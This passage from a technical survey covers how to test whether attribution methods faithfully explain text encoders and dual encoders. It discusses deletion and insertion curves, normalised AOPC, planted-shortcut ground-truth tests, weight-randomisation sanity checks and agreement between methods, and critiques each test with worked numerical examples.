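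## Deletion and insertion tests for pairs of texts

An attribution matrix ranks the words, whether its rows refer to input words or hidden positions. If the ranking is faithful, removing the words with the highest attributions should lower the score more than removing others. Deletion and insertion tests check this by running the encoder on incomplete texts, so they work with any attribution method and any encoder.

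### From a ranking to an area

Hold the second text $b$ fixed and order the $n$ tokens of the first text $a$ from the highest attribution to the lowest. Let $T_k$ be the first $k$ tokens in this order. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when we remove them, and sufficiency is the fall when we keep only them:

$$\mathrm{comp}_k=f(a,b)-f(a\setminus T_k,\,b),\qquad \mathrm{suff}_k=f(a,b)-f(T_k,\,b).$$

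DeYoung and colleagues (2020) introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency for classifiers. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing the top-ranked words lowers the model's score substantially, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words lowers it little.

Both values depend on $k$. A deletion curve plots the score as we remove tokens in order, and an insertion curve plots it as we add them to an empty text in the same order. The area under each curve is its average height:

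$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(a\setminus T_k,\,b),\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(T_k,\,b).$$

Papers differ in how they scale these sums and which steps they include. Average comprehensiveness is the full score minus $\mathrm{Del}$, so the two contain the same information. Some papers call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). DecompX used the same kind of average in its masking tests on classifiers.

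Suppose a simple encoder gives "roasted coffee beans" and another text a score of 0.9, to which "coffee" contributes 0.6, "beans" 0.2 and "roasted" 0.1.

| Order | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| coffee, beans, roasted | 0.325 | 0.575 |
| Random, averaged over all orders | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| roasted, beans, coffee | 0.575 | 0.325 |

The test needs a random order as a control because removing words usually lowers the score in any order. A falling curve is evidence of faithfulness only if it falls faster than the curve for a random order. Over the full range of $k$, random deletion and random insertion have the same expected area under the curve, since removing $k$ random words leaves $n-k$ random words.

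In this example the two areas always add up to 0.9, so the insertion test only repeats the deletion test. Real encoders are less simple, and the sum can vary. If a text mentions coffee twice and either mention is enough for the match, removing one mention leaves the deletion curve high, while adding one brings the insertion curve to its full height.

Both tests depend only on the ranking of the tokens by attribution value, so multiplying every correct value by 100 leaves the areas under the curves unchanged. A completeness check would catch this error.

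### One text or both

With two texts, we can delete tokens from one while holding the other fixed, or delete tokens from both. To rank the tokens of one text, we sum each row of the pair matrix, which discards the information about which tokens were matched. In the earlier example, two encoders compare "doctor" and "car" with "physician" and "vehicle". Encoder A matches the synonyms and encoder B matches each word with the wrong partner, but the row sums don't show this difference.

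| Words removed | Score, encoder A | Score, encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| doctor | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| doctor, car | 0 | 0 |
| doctor, physician | 0.4 | 0 |
| doctor, vehicle | 0 | 0.4 |

A one-sided test checks only the row or column sums of a matrix, so a matrix with the wrong matches can pass it. Deleting tokens from both texts does separate the two encoders.

We cannot delete a single cell, because removing "doctor" and "physician" also removes every other match that involves either word. To isolate one cell, we need the double difference, which compares removing the words separately with removing them together.

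We must also decide what to measure after each deletion. The similarity score is the obvious choice because the attribution divides it up. The change in the embedding is easy to measure but doesn't involve the other text. Search engine users see the ranking of documents, but the ranking can stay the same even when the scores change a lot. If "best" in a query raises every document's score by the same amount, removing it changes all the scores but not the order.

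To ask why document $d_1$ ranked above $d_2$ for a query $q$, we can measure the margin between them:

$$f(q,d_1)-f(q,d_2)=g(q)^{\top}\big(h(d_1)-h(d_2)\big).$$

The margin is a dot product, so we can attribute it to query words and run the usual deletion tests on it. A word like "best" then correctly gets no attribution.

### Distance to the full sentence

Vasileiou and Eberle tested BiLRP with an insertion test on one sentence at a time. They ranked each token by the sum of its relevance scores with the other sentence. They started from a sequence of mask tokens and restored the real tokens in order of relevance, in steps of 4% of the sentence. SGPT has no mask token, so they used a space token instead. After each step, they measured the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of the partial and full sentences. They then repeated the procedure for the other sentence.

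A good ranking should make the distance fall quickly, so a smaller area is better. The table gives the average areas for 1,379 pairs from the STS benchmark and 100 pairs from BIOSSES, a collection of biomedical sentences. "Token vectors" means comparing the encoder's token vectors directly.

| Dataset and encoder | Random | Token vectors | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS, BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
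| STS, multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| STS, SBERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| STS, SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |
| BIOSSES, BERT | 9.63 | 9.66 | 9.72 | 7.55 |
| BIOSSES, multilingual BERT | 6.58 | 6.38 | 6.42 | 5.34 |
| BIOSSES, SBERT | 15.59 | 15.43 | 15.77 | 13.36 |
| BIOSSES, SGPT | 23.67 | 23.29 | 23.30 | 22.28 |

BiLRP has the lowest area in every row, and Vasileiou and Eberle found its advantage over each alternative statistically significant. The other two methods do no better than a random order in 6 of their 16 cells, so beating them would mean little by itself, which makes the comparison with the random column important.

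Compared with the random order, BiLRP reduces the area on the STS benchmark by 24% for BERT, 20% for multilingual BERT and 16% for SBERT, but by only 7% for SGPT. The gain for SGPT may be small because the model processes text from left to right, because it had no mask token, or because its version of BiLRP lacked the rule for activation functions, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

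A more basic problem is that the ranking depends on both sentences in the pair, but the distance compares a sentence only with altered versions of itself. Suppose a sentence has the embedding $(1,1)$ and its partner has $(1,0)$. Deleting one word changes the first embedding to $(1,0)$, and deleting another changes it to $(0.5,1)$.

| Embedding after deletion | Distance moved | Change in dot product | Change in cosine |
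|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | +0.29 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.26 |

The first word matters twice as much as the second when measured by distance, but not at all when measured by dot product. It lowers the cosine similarity. An attribution that correctly ranked the second word highest would score worse on the distance test.

The measure does have some value, because the distance limits how far the score can move:

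$$|f(a',b)-f(a,b)|\le \lVert g(a')-g(a)\rVert\,\lVert h(b)\rVert,$$

where $a'$ is the partial text. If a few words almost reproduce the sentence's embedding, they also almost reproduce its dot product with any partner. But the order that shrinks the distance fastest is the same for every partner, whereas a faithful attribution should change when the partner changes. A method that ignored the second sentence completely could get the best possible result.

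The areas are therefore good evidence that BiLRP finds words that shape an embedding, but weaker evidence that it finds the words behind a particular match. A better test would take the dot product of each partial embedding with the other sentence's embedding. This procedure already computes the partial embeddings, so the test would require no extra encoder runs.

### Similarity tests on captions and photographs

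Moeller and colleagues measured the similarity score itself, but between captions and photographs, so their results are only indirect evidence about pairs of texts. Following Sammani and colleagues (2023), they removed or inserted the most highly attributed parts of one input and kept the other unchanged. The table gives the areas for the tests that changed the caption. The tuned model is an open version of CLIP that they trained further on captions from the COCO photograph collection, and the other is OpenAI's original CLIP.

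| Method | Tuned, deletion | Tuned, insertion | OpenAI, deletion | OpenAI, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 4.32 | 9.26 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| InteractionLIME | 4.05 | 9.89 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Products of output vectors | 6.28 | 7.82 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Products of hidden vectors | 7.41 | 6.72 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| Interaction-CAM | 7.86 | 7.77 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| Random order | 7.52 | 7.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

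A smaller area is better for deletion and a larger one for insertion. Integrated Jacobians beat the random order, with a deletion area 43% smaller for the tuned model and 19% smaller for OpenAI's. Interaction-CAM, the same method with a single step, does slightly worse than random in both deletion tests, so the extra steps along the path seem to be worth the computation.

InteractionLIME, the bilinear version of LIME, does best on the tuned model's captions. It has an advantage in this kind of test because it is fitted to the scores of masked inputs, which the test also uses. The advantage disappears for images, which have many more parts to fit. For the tuned model, its image deletion area is 83.4, compared with 85.0 for a random order and 65.9 for integrated Jacobians.

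Random deletion and random insertion should have nearly equal areas, and they do for the tuned model's captions and for both models' images. For OpenAI's model and captions, however, the areas are 1.31 and 0.96, so these two values should be treated with caution. The two curves may have included different endpoints, which matters more for short captions than for images. Comparing methods within a column is still reasonable.

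These attributions came from the second-to-last layer, so the test also checks whether an attribution to a hidden position can be read as an attribution to the input word at that position. The results suggest that it can for captions in these models, at least well enough to rank the words.

### Choosing the best subset of both inputs

Baniecki and colleagues delete from both inputs together. For every size $k$, they use an explanation to choose the $k$ tokens, from either input, that it predicts will give the highest score, and the $k$ tokens that it predicts will give the lowest. They then run the encoder on both selections and add up the differences:

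$$\mathrm{AID}=\sum_{k}\big[v(M_k^{\max})-v(M_k^{\min})\big],$$

where $v$ is the encoder's actual score for the tokens that remain. AID stands for the area between the insertion and deletion curves. A random explanation scores 0 on average.

This definition can account for interactions between words that a ranking would miss. Suppose "coffee" alone adds 0.3 to a score, while "not" and "good" add nothing separately but 0.5 together. The best single word is "coffee", but the best pair is "not" and "good", so no fixed ranking of the three words can produce both selections. Finding the best subset takes a lot of computation for long inputs, so the program builds the subset greedily and may miss the best one.

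FIxLIP fits a model to the scores of randomly masked inputs. On 1,000 captioned photographs, it did better than integrated Jacobians and Grad-ECLIP. Unlike the gradient-based methods, it also found tokens whose removal raised the similarity. In a separate test with random subsets, Baniecki and colleagues compared the scores that each explanation predicted with the actual scores, and the alternatives to FIxLIP reached a rank correlation of only about 0.5.

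Integrated Jacobians thus did well in their developers' own test but poorly in this one. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that the method fails because it covers only pairs across the two inputs, leaving out single tokens and pairs within one input. This is plausible, since the score of a half-masked caption also depends on how its remaining words combine. But the test favours FIxLIP, which fits scores under the same kind of masking the test uses. Its success shows that it predicts masked scores well, which is the right standard only if we want to know what the encoder does with masked inputs.

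### Measuring the effect on retrieval

Grad-ECLIP's text test measures ranking instead of similarity. Zhao and colleagues deleted or inserted one caption word at a time for five steps and recorded how often CLIP found the right image for a caption, or the right caption for an image. For image retrieval, Grad-ECLIP had a small lead in the deletion test and an insertion area of 0.129, compared with 0.115 for the next best method. For caption retrieval, its deletion area was 0.177 against 0.208, and its insertion area was 0.254 against 0.230.

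The comparison has no random-order baseline, but we can roughly guess how one would score. If a caption has ten words, five deletion steps leave between five and nine words, while five insertion steps give between one and five. A random order should therefore have a higher area in deletion than in insertion, because more text remains. Grad-ECLIP's insertion areas are instead higher than its deletion areas, by about 0.03 and 0.08, so it is probably better than a random order.

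Its lead over the other methods is less certain. The significance tests compare the curves step by step, which gives only five pairs of points for captions, and neighbouring points on a curve are not independent. A test that treated each caption as one observation would be more convincing.

### Erasing features from a document's embedding

*Xetrieval* tests a dense retriever by editing a document's embedding instead of its text. It explains a match through features, which are directions in the embedding space with short descriptions such as "Capitalist employment and wage labor". The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each embedding from a few such directions. The method selects features that are active in both the query and the document. These include features that appear only in extra versions of the document's embedding, which emphasise its summary, its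 purpose or the questions it could answer.

The test keeps the query fixed. If $z$ is the document's embedding, $\beta$ the autoencoder's constant term and $\Pi_S$ the projection onto the selected directions, erasing those directions gives

$$z_{\text{erased}}=z-\Pi_S(z-\beta).$$

The opposite test keeps only the selected part, $\beta+\Pi_S(z-\beta)$. Both tests normalise the result and compare its cosine with the original cosine, so the first corresponds to comprehensiveness and the second to sufficiency.

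On seven datasets, erasing the selected features lowered the similarity, and keeping only those features raised it. Both effects were larger on average than with features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Features active in the document but not shared with the query had the opposite effects.

The signs of these effects are not very surprising. If a query and a document both point along some direction, removing it from the document will usually lower their cosine. Keeping only that direction can raise the cosine above its original value, as $(1,1)$ becomes a perfect match for $(1,0)$ when we drop its second entry. Comparing the sizes of the effects is more informative, and the experiment rightly uses the same number of features for both methods. However, the ordinary autoencoder must use all its shared features, while *Xetrieval* picks its most active ones from a set that can be larger.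 Part of *Xetrieval*'s lead may come from this selection.

Subtracting a token's vector from the embedding doesn't test token attributions either. With DecompX, removing $g_{\leftarrow i}$ changes the dot product by exactly the attribution of token $i$, whatever that attribution is, so every method of this form would pass. A real test has to remove the word from the text before encoding it.

### Deleted words make unfamiliar text

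Removing the word from the input raises the same problem as the masking methods, since an encoder may treat fragments differently from complete sentences. A fall in the score could mean that the word mattered, or just that the encoder handles fragments badly. Huang and Chan (2026) repeat this common objection to deletion tests in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, and Hase and colleagues (2021) raised the same concern about tests of feature importance.

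The objection applies strongly to Vasileiou and Eberle's test, which starts from a sentence made entirely of mask tokens. BERT was trained to fill in a small share of masked words, not to embed a sentence in which nearly all the words are masked. Yet the area depends heavily on the first few insertions, and Vasileiou and Eberle cite the steep initial fall in distance as BiLRP's main strength.

Comparison with a random deletion order addresses part of the objection, because random deletion also produces fragments. If an attribution beats the random order at every number of deletions, the amount of missing text cannot explain the difference. But one fragment can be stranger than another of the same length, so a method might do well by finding the words whose removal most disrupts the encoding, even if those words contributed little to the original match.

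Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs, so that the inputs used in the test resemble its training data. ROAR (remove and retrain), a test that Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, removes the highest-ranked features from all the training and test data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls.

Retraining makes the inputs familiar, but it produces a different encoder from the one the attribution explains. Suppose an encoder relies on "coffee" and ignores "beans", although both words appear in the same documents. After we remove "coffee" everywhere, a new encoder can learn to use "beans" and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then give a low score to an attribution that correctly identified "coffee" as important to the original encoder. The test measures whether the removed words held information that no other words supplied, which is useful for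 judging a dataset but isn't faithfulness to a given model.

ROAR would also be awkward for dual encoders. A document's attributions depend on the query, so each query would require different deletions from the document. Training normally compares a single embedding of the document with many queries at once, but with ROAR the document would have a different embedding for each query.

Moeller and colleagues answered Hooker and colleagues' criticism by replacing words instead of deleting them. They replaced one object in a caption with a plausible object that was not in the photograph, so the caption was still normal language. The similarity fell for 95.2% of examples from COCO and 89.1% from a second dataset. The attribution between the changed word and the original object's region fell in 95.2% and 74.1% of cases, respectively.

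This test is better evidence than deletion for questions about particular words, but it has limits. When the score falls, attributions that approximately sum to the score must also fall somewhere, most likely at the changed word. The test also checks only the direction of the change, so an attribution that fell by a tenth of the correct amount would pass. A stricter test on the same captions would compare how much the score falls with how much the attribution falls.

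In a third approach, Baniecki and colleagues raise FIxLIP's keep probability to give more weight to lightly masked inputs. If we care about normal text, the first part of the deletion curve matters more, so it makes sense to report it separately instead of averaging over the whole curve. Any deletion test on two texts could include this without retraining.

### Areas from different encoders

Raw areas also do not show which of two encoders has the more faithful attributions. On the STS benchmark, BiLRP's area is 4.92 for multilingual BERT and 22.70 for SGPT, but the random order has areas of 6.16 and 24.41. Most of the difference between the encoders comes from how far apart each one places its embeddings. Dividing by the random area removes this difference in scale, so the percentages above are easier to compare.

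Even those percentages can be misleading, because encoders differ in how much the best word order for the test can outperform a random one. If a score depends equally on every word, all orders give the same area, so a perfectly faithful attribution does no better than chance. If an encoder relies on one word in each sentence, a good ranking can do much better than chance.

Edin and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a normalised AOPC, which places a result between the worst and the best orders for the same model and text:

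$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

A value of 1 means no order could have done better. If all orders do equally well, the denominator is zero and the text can't be used to distinguish good rankings from bad ones.

We can find the best order for ten tokens by scoring each of their 1,024 subsets once, then building up the order from smaller subsets to larger ones. We don't need to score all 3,628,800 orders separately, because every step of any order produces one of these subsets. With a dual encoder, we can also store the subset embeddings and reuse them for any partner text. A 20-token sentence has over a million subsets, so longer texts need an approximate search.

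Baniecki and colleagues use a simpler normalisation on their image and text encoders. They set the score of the full input to 100% and the score of the fully masked input to 0%. This puts the curves of different models on a common scale but doesn't account for the best order that each model allows.

### How much text each method keeps

A third objection concerns tests that use the sizes of the attributions instead of their order. Huang and Chan examine two such measures for text generators, Soft-NC for comprehensiveness and Soft-NS for sufficiency. These treat each attribution $s_i$, scaled to between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping token $i$. They set the vectors of the other tokens to zero and measure how far the model's predicted probabilities for the next word move. If $D(x)$ is the distance between the predictions for an altered input $x$ and those for the original, then

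$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max\big(0,\,D(\varnothing)-D(x_{\text{keep}})\big)}{D(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{D(x_{\text{remove}})}{D(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $\varnothing$ is an input with every vector set to zero, $x_{\text{keep}}$ keeps each token $i$ with probability $s_i$, and $x_{\text{remove}}$ removes it with that probability. Higher values are better for both metrics.

A method with high average scores keeps more tokens and so looks more sufficient, even if it chooses them badly. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, which they choose for each method so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ they become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6, and their order stays the same. The corrected measure is the area under the curve as $\pi$ goes from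 0.05 to 0.95.

The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, adapted from Grad-ECLIP.

| Method | Words kept on average | Original Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
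| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |

Random scores came second under the original measure and last under the corrected one. Value Zeroing rose from last to second. The last two columns use different scales, so only the order within each is meaningful.

Under corrected Soft-NC, random scores still beat five of the eight methods on these film reviews. Huang and Chan report that the methods generally outperformed random scores only when $\pi$ was above one half. They can't tell whether this is because the models need context or because the methods misidentify the most important words.

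Most tests on dual encoders avoid the problem by removing a fixed number of tokens. Vasileiou and Eberle restore the same fraction of a sentence for every method at each step, and *Xetrieval* matches the number of features. The correction would matter if someone used the sizes of pair attributions as probabilities. Those attributions can be negative, so they would first need rescaling to between 0 and 1. Using absolute values would treat the word that lowered the similarity most as important, while mapping the lowest value to 0 would treat it as the least important word in the text.

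Huang and Chan also distinguish two ways of running such tests. The usual one lets the model recompute its attention weights for the altered input, and the other keeps the weights from the original text. Running both would be useful for BiLRP and DecompX, which hold attention constant. If their rankings did well with fixed attention but badly with recomputed attention, the likely cause would be that the methods leave out how words affect the attention weights. If the rankings did badly in both tests, the cause would be something else, such as how the methods treat normalisation or activation functions.

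## Tests with a known answer, randomised models and agreement between methods

Deletion tests depend on how an encoder treats damaged text, and most of them reveal little about which words it matched. Training an encoder to follow a simple rule avoids both problems. The rule determines the correct matches for every pair of texts, so one can check the attribution against them.

### Copying a known rule into a network

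For their digit-matching test, Eberle and colleagues hard-coded a function that counts the matches between two random six-digit sequences, then trained a network to reproduce its output. The network receives each digit as a vector of ten numbers, and the vectors of different digits overlap so that the task is not too easy. Two hidden layers of 100 units and a top layer of 50 turn each sequence into an embedding. After 10,000 training steps, the error between the network's scores and the true counts was about 0.001.

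The attribution $R$ and the truth $T$ are both six-by-six matrices, and $T$ has a 1 for every matching pair of digits and a 0 elsewhere. The test measures the cosine between them:

$$\cos(R,T)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}R_{ij}T_{ij}}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the two patterns are identical apart from their scale. Values in the wrong cells lower the cosine, whether they are positive or negative.

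| Method | What it computes for two input values | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Their product, squared | 0.31 |
| Curvature | The score's second derivative, squared | 0.30 |
| Hessian × Product | Their product times the second derivative | 0.77 |
| BiLRP, γ = 0.09 | Relevance passed back through the layers | 0.89 |

If the digits are uniformly random and any position can match any other, 3.6 of the 36 pairs match on average, and splitting the score evenly across all pairs gives a cosine of about 0.3 with the truth. Saliency and curvature therefore did no better than this even split, which contains no information about the matches.

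BiLRP's improvement over Hessian × Product, from 0.77 to 0.89, comes entirely from the parameter γ. Eberle and colleagues found that the best value of γ was small but above zero. They could determine this because they had ground truth to compare with, which nobody has for a search engine's encoder. The text version of BiLRP uses other rules instead of γ, so the 0.89 score does not measure how well those rules work.

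### Counting shared nouns

Vasileiou and Eberle tested those rules on sentences with a noun-counting encoder. They fine-tuned BERT-base, with a pooling layer that computes a weight for each token, to predict how many nouns and proper nouns two sentences from the STS benchmark share. The rank correlation between predicted and true counts was 0.94 on the training pairs and 0.89 on the test pairs. The truth matrix marks the pairs of identical noun tokens.

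BiLRP had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the ground truth, compared with 0.67 for multiplying token vectors directly and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. Hessian × Product scored lower than direct multiplication even though it was much more selective for nouns, probably because it also produced many negative values.

The 0.67 is less impressive than it seems, because a program that links all identical words equally can score about as high without using the encoder. If two sentences share four words, of which two are nouns, that program has a cosine of $\sqrt{2/4}\approx0.71$. A program that links only identical nouns would score 1. BiLRP has no built-in preference for nouns, so its result still counts in its favour. A stricter experiment would train another encoder to count shared verbs and check whether the attributions for the same sentences move from the nouns to the verbs.

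An average cosine also doesn't show what kind of error a method makes. For example, suppose two ten-token sentences share two nouns, and an attribution gives both correct cells a value of 1. The cosine is 0.82 if the attribution also gives one wrong cell a value of 1 and the other wrong cells 0, and it is also 0.82 if all 98 wrong cells get 0.1. A reader would see a false match in the first matrix and faint noise in the second. Counting how often the largest cells are correct would distinguish the two cases.

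### The right count by another route

Both experiments use the task definition to decide which attributions are correct, but the networks are trained only to produce the right number. Suppose "guitar" appears in the training sentences only together with "playing". An encoder could count the shared word "playing" instead and still get every total right. A faithful attribution would then link the two occurrences of "playing", and the test would score this as an error.

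This is a minor problem for the digits because they are random. No digit can stand in for another, and replacing one produces another ordinary input that the network also scores correctly, so the score must depend on each match by the right amount. Eberle and colleagues argue that the network and the hard-coded function are copies of each other, so their explanations should be the same. That holds for methods that only compare scores for real sequences, but derivatives also depend on how the network responds to vectors between those of real digits, where the function is undefined.

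For sentences the problem is larger, because shared nouns tend to come with shared articles and verbs. The noun counter's mean squared error was 0.21 on the training pairs and 0.87 on the test pairs. The test error corresponds to missing the count by nearly one noun, so the encoder did not follow the rule exactly on new sentences. A cosine below 1 could therefore come from errors in the attribution or in the encoder. A high cosine is stronger evidence that the attribution is faithful, since the method's errors would otherwise have to cancel the encoder's departures from the rule.

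One can test directly whether the model counts shared nouns by editing the sentences. Replacing a shared noun in one sentence with a noun that the other lacks should lower the predicted count by one, and replacing a shared verb should leave it unchanged. The cosine would be more informative if it were computed only on the pairs that pass both checks.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, address the problem of other routes to the label by basing the rule on tokens absent from the original data. They took datasets for classifying sentiment and toxic comments and enlarged each by 20%, adding ordinary texts with special tokens inserted at random positions. These tokens determine the label regardless of the rest of the text. In the simplest version, the token #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1. In another, these tokens count only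 if a further special token is present. In a third, both tokens are present and their order determines the label.

Two checks then establish that the classifier relies on the planted tokens. On a test set where every text contains the shortcut, it must label nearly all texts correctly, and a classifier trained on the original data must do no better than chance. BERT scored at least 99.7% on all nine test sets, while the classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%. The other words therefore did not help predict the labels, and any faithful ranking should put the planted tokens at the top.

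Bastings and colleagues measured the share of planted tokens that each method placed at the top. These are the results for BERT on short film reviews:

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients from mask tokens | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients from padding | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
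| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The padding row should worry users of integrated Jacobians, which also start from padding. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps hardly changed the results, so numerical error is probably not the main cause. But these models are classifiers, and each figure comes from a single trained model, so the same comparison on a dual encoder could turn out differently.

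Gradient length did best, but it has no sign, so it can't distinguish a word that raises a similarity score from one that lowers it. It also did well only on BERT. In an LSTM, an older network that reads text word by word, it found only about half of the planted tokens when the shortcut involved two tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that skip connections make BERT's gradients less noisy. Gradient × input, which failed on BERT, found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but only 35% of the tokens for one of the two-token shortcuts. A method's good result on one model and one rule therefore doesn't reliably predict its results on others.

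For a dual encoder, the shortcut has to involve both texts. We could insert #0 or #1 at random into the first text of some training pairs and #2 or #3 into the second. The target similarity would be high for #0 with #2 and for #1 with #3, and low for the other two combinations. Neither token alone predicts the score, so the encoder has to match them. It can do this with a single embedding entry that is +1 for #0 and #2 and −1 for #1 and #3, because the product of the two texts' entries is +1 for the high-similarity combinations and −1 for the others.

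The cell for the two planted tokens should have the largest absolute value in the matrix and the sign that the rule requires. Since the partners are different tokens, a program that links identical words would fail the test. Putting two independent codes in each text would show whether a method links each code to its own partner or just gives all the planted tokens high totals.

The planted pairs need explicit target scores during training. Dual encoders often learn by treating the other texts in a batch as non-matches, but about half of these would contain the correct partner by chance. Even a method that passed this test perfectly might not be faithful on ordinary sentences, where matches are weaker and involve more words than a planted rule does.

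### Randomising the weights

Planting a rule requires training a new encoder, whereas weight randomisation starts from the encoder in use and replaces its learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that an attribution which barely changes when the weights do can't help anyone debug the model. They randomise all the weights at once, layer by layer in a cascade, or in a single layer while the others keep their trained values. In a companion test, they retrain the model on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), these tests showed that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two popular methods for images, depend on neither the weights nor the training data, although both did well on other measures.

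We can sometimes find a fault in an attribution method with the single-layer version without running it. Attention rollout, for example, uses only attention weights. Randomising the value map and the feed-forward block of the last layer changes the embedding but not the attention weights, so rollout returns exactly the same values. It therefore can't reflect anything the encoder learned in those parts.

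Randomising the whole encoder gives results that are harder to interpret, because skip connections carry token identity through random layers. In a Siamese encoder with random weights and average pooling, each token's input vector reaches the last layer mixed with the random output of the blocks. Suppose "coffee" ends as $x+u$ in one text and $x+v$ in the other, while "tea" ends as $y+w$, where $x$, $y$, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The dot product of the two "coffee" vectors is 1, and that of either one with the "tea" vector is 0.

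An encoder with random weights still matches identical words, so a faithful attribution must show those matches. Randomising the input vectors as well does not remove the effect, because a word such as "coffee" would have the same random vector in both texts. If the attribution matrices for a trained and a random encoder look alike, the method may be insensitive to the weights, or both encoders may be matching identical words.

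One way to tell these explanations apart is to leave out the cells that join identical words and correlate the rest. A better way is to compute the double differences from masking for both encoders. If these measured effects barely change between the encoders, the attribution shouldn't change much either, but the method has failed if they change a lot and the attribution doesn't.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports a related problem with images, where the outcome of the test depends on the data. It uses tasks where each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. On these tasks, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random model. So guided backpropagation passes or fails depending on the task. The text equivalent would be sentence pairs that share many words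 that have no effect on the score, such as the shared verbs in the noun-counting task.

Passing the test is weak evidence too, because a method that returns little but noisy derivatives would also pass. New weights produce new noise, so the correlation with the old attributions falls to zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients on an image classifier dropped close to zero once the last layer was random, and stayed there as the randomisation continued. The paper suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. If so, the correlation would drop whether or not the original attributions were faithful.

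*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) applies a different version of the check to networks that plan delivery routes. Afifi deletes the customer with the highest attribution and records how often the network's next choice changes. With a transformer-style encoder, the choice changed in 47% of cases for the trained network and 27% for a random one, a ratio of about 1.7. For two graph-based encoders, the ratios were about 3.5 and 4.2. Afifi concludes that part of the transformer-style encoder's attributions comes from its architecture rather than training.

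The experiment doesn't show whether the attributions depend on the weights. An attribution method could pick out entirely different customers in the random network and still be right about which ones matter there, so deleting them would change that network's choices too. Testing this requires comparing the attributions from the two networks directly.

### When methods agree or disagree

Agreement between two methods on the same pair of texts is stronger evidence that they are right when they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each method finds the strongest match among 100 cells 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong cells, they agree on the right cell in 49% of cases and on a wrong one in less than 0.1%, so agreement is nearly conclusive. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are wrong in 30% of cases.

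Gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero are close to this second case. They had the same precision on BERT in all nine of Bastings and colleagues' tests, and both missed 71% of the single planted tokens in short film reviews. They probably agree because BERT normalises its input vectors before the first layer, so shrinking the vectors towards zero barely changes what the layers receive, and the extra steps in integrated gradients add nothing.

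Methods for dual encoders also often share assumptions. BiLRP and DecompX hold the same quantities fixed, so both would miss a word that matters only because it directs attention to another word. Exact and approximate integrated Jacobians use the same path and derivatives, so their agreement doesn't test either choice. A match found by both BiLRP and double differences from masking is better supported, because BiLRP's rule for passing relevance backwards is unlikely to cause the same error as a badly encoded fragment left by masking.

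Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that one of them is wrong. In one film review that Bastings and colleagues ran through a BERT classifier, the word "eastwood" had the highest importance by gradient length, the lowest by LIME and by gradient × input, and a middling one by integrated gradients. Gradient length measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the word's vector, while LIME estimates what happens when the word is missing, so a word can score high on one and low on the other. But a developer who wants to know whether the classifier associates certain names with a label would not know which method to trust.

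Afifi compared plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which measures contributions relative to a reference input. In the deletion test, the rate at which removing the top customer changed the network's choice differed by at most 0.02 between the three methods. But for the transformer-style encoder, plain gradients attributed about 60% of the importance to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients attributed the largest share, over 40%, to delivery time windows. Afifi takes this as evidence that equally faithful attributions can give different explanations.

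They can, but this experiment is a weak example. The deletion test altered whole customers, while the methods disagreed about which properties of the customers mattered, so the test could not have shown which method was right. One-sided deletion has the same limitation when two pair matrices disagree only about the matches. In that case, the double difference for the disputed cell is the better check.

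## Checking conclusions about encoders with controlled inputs

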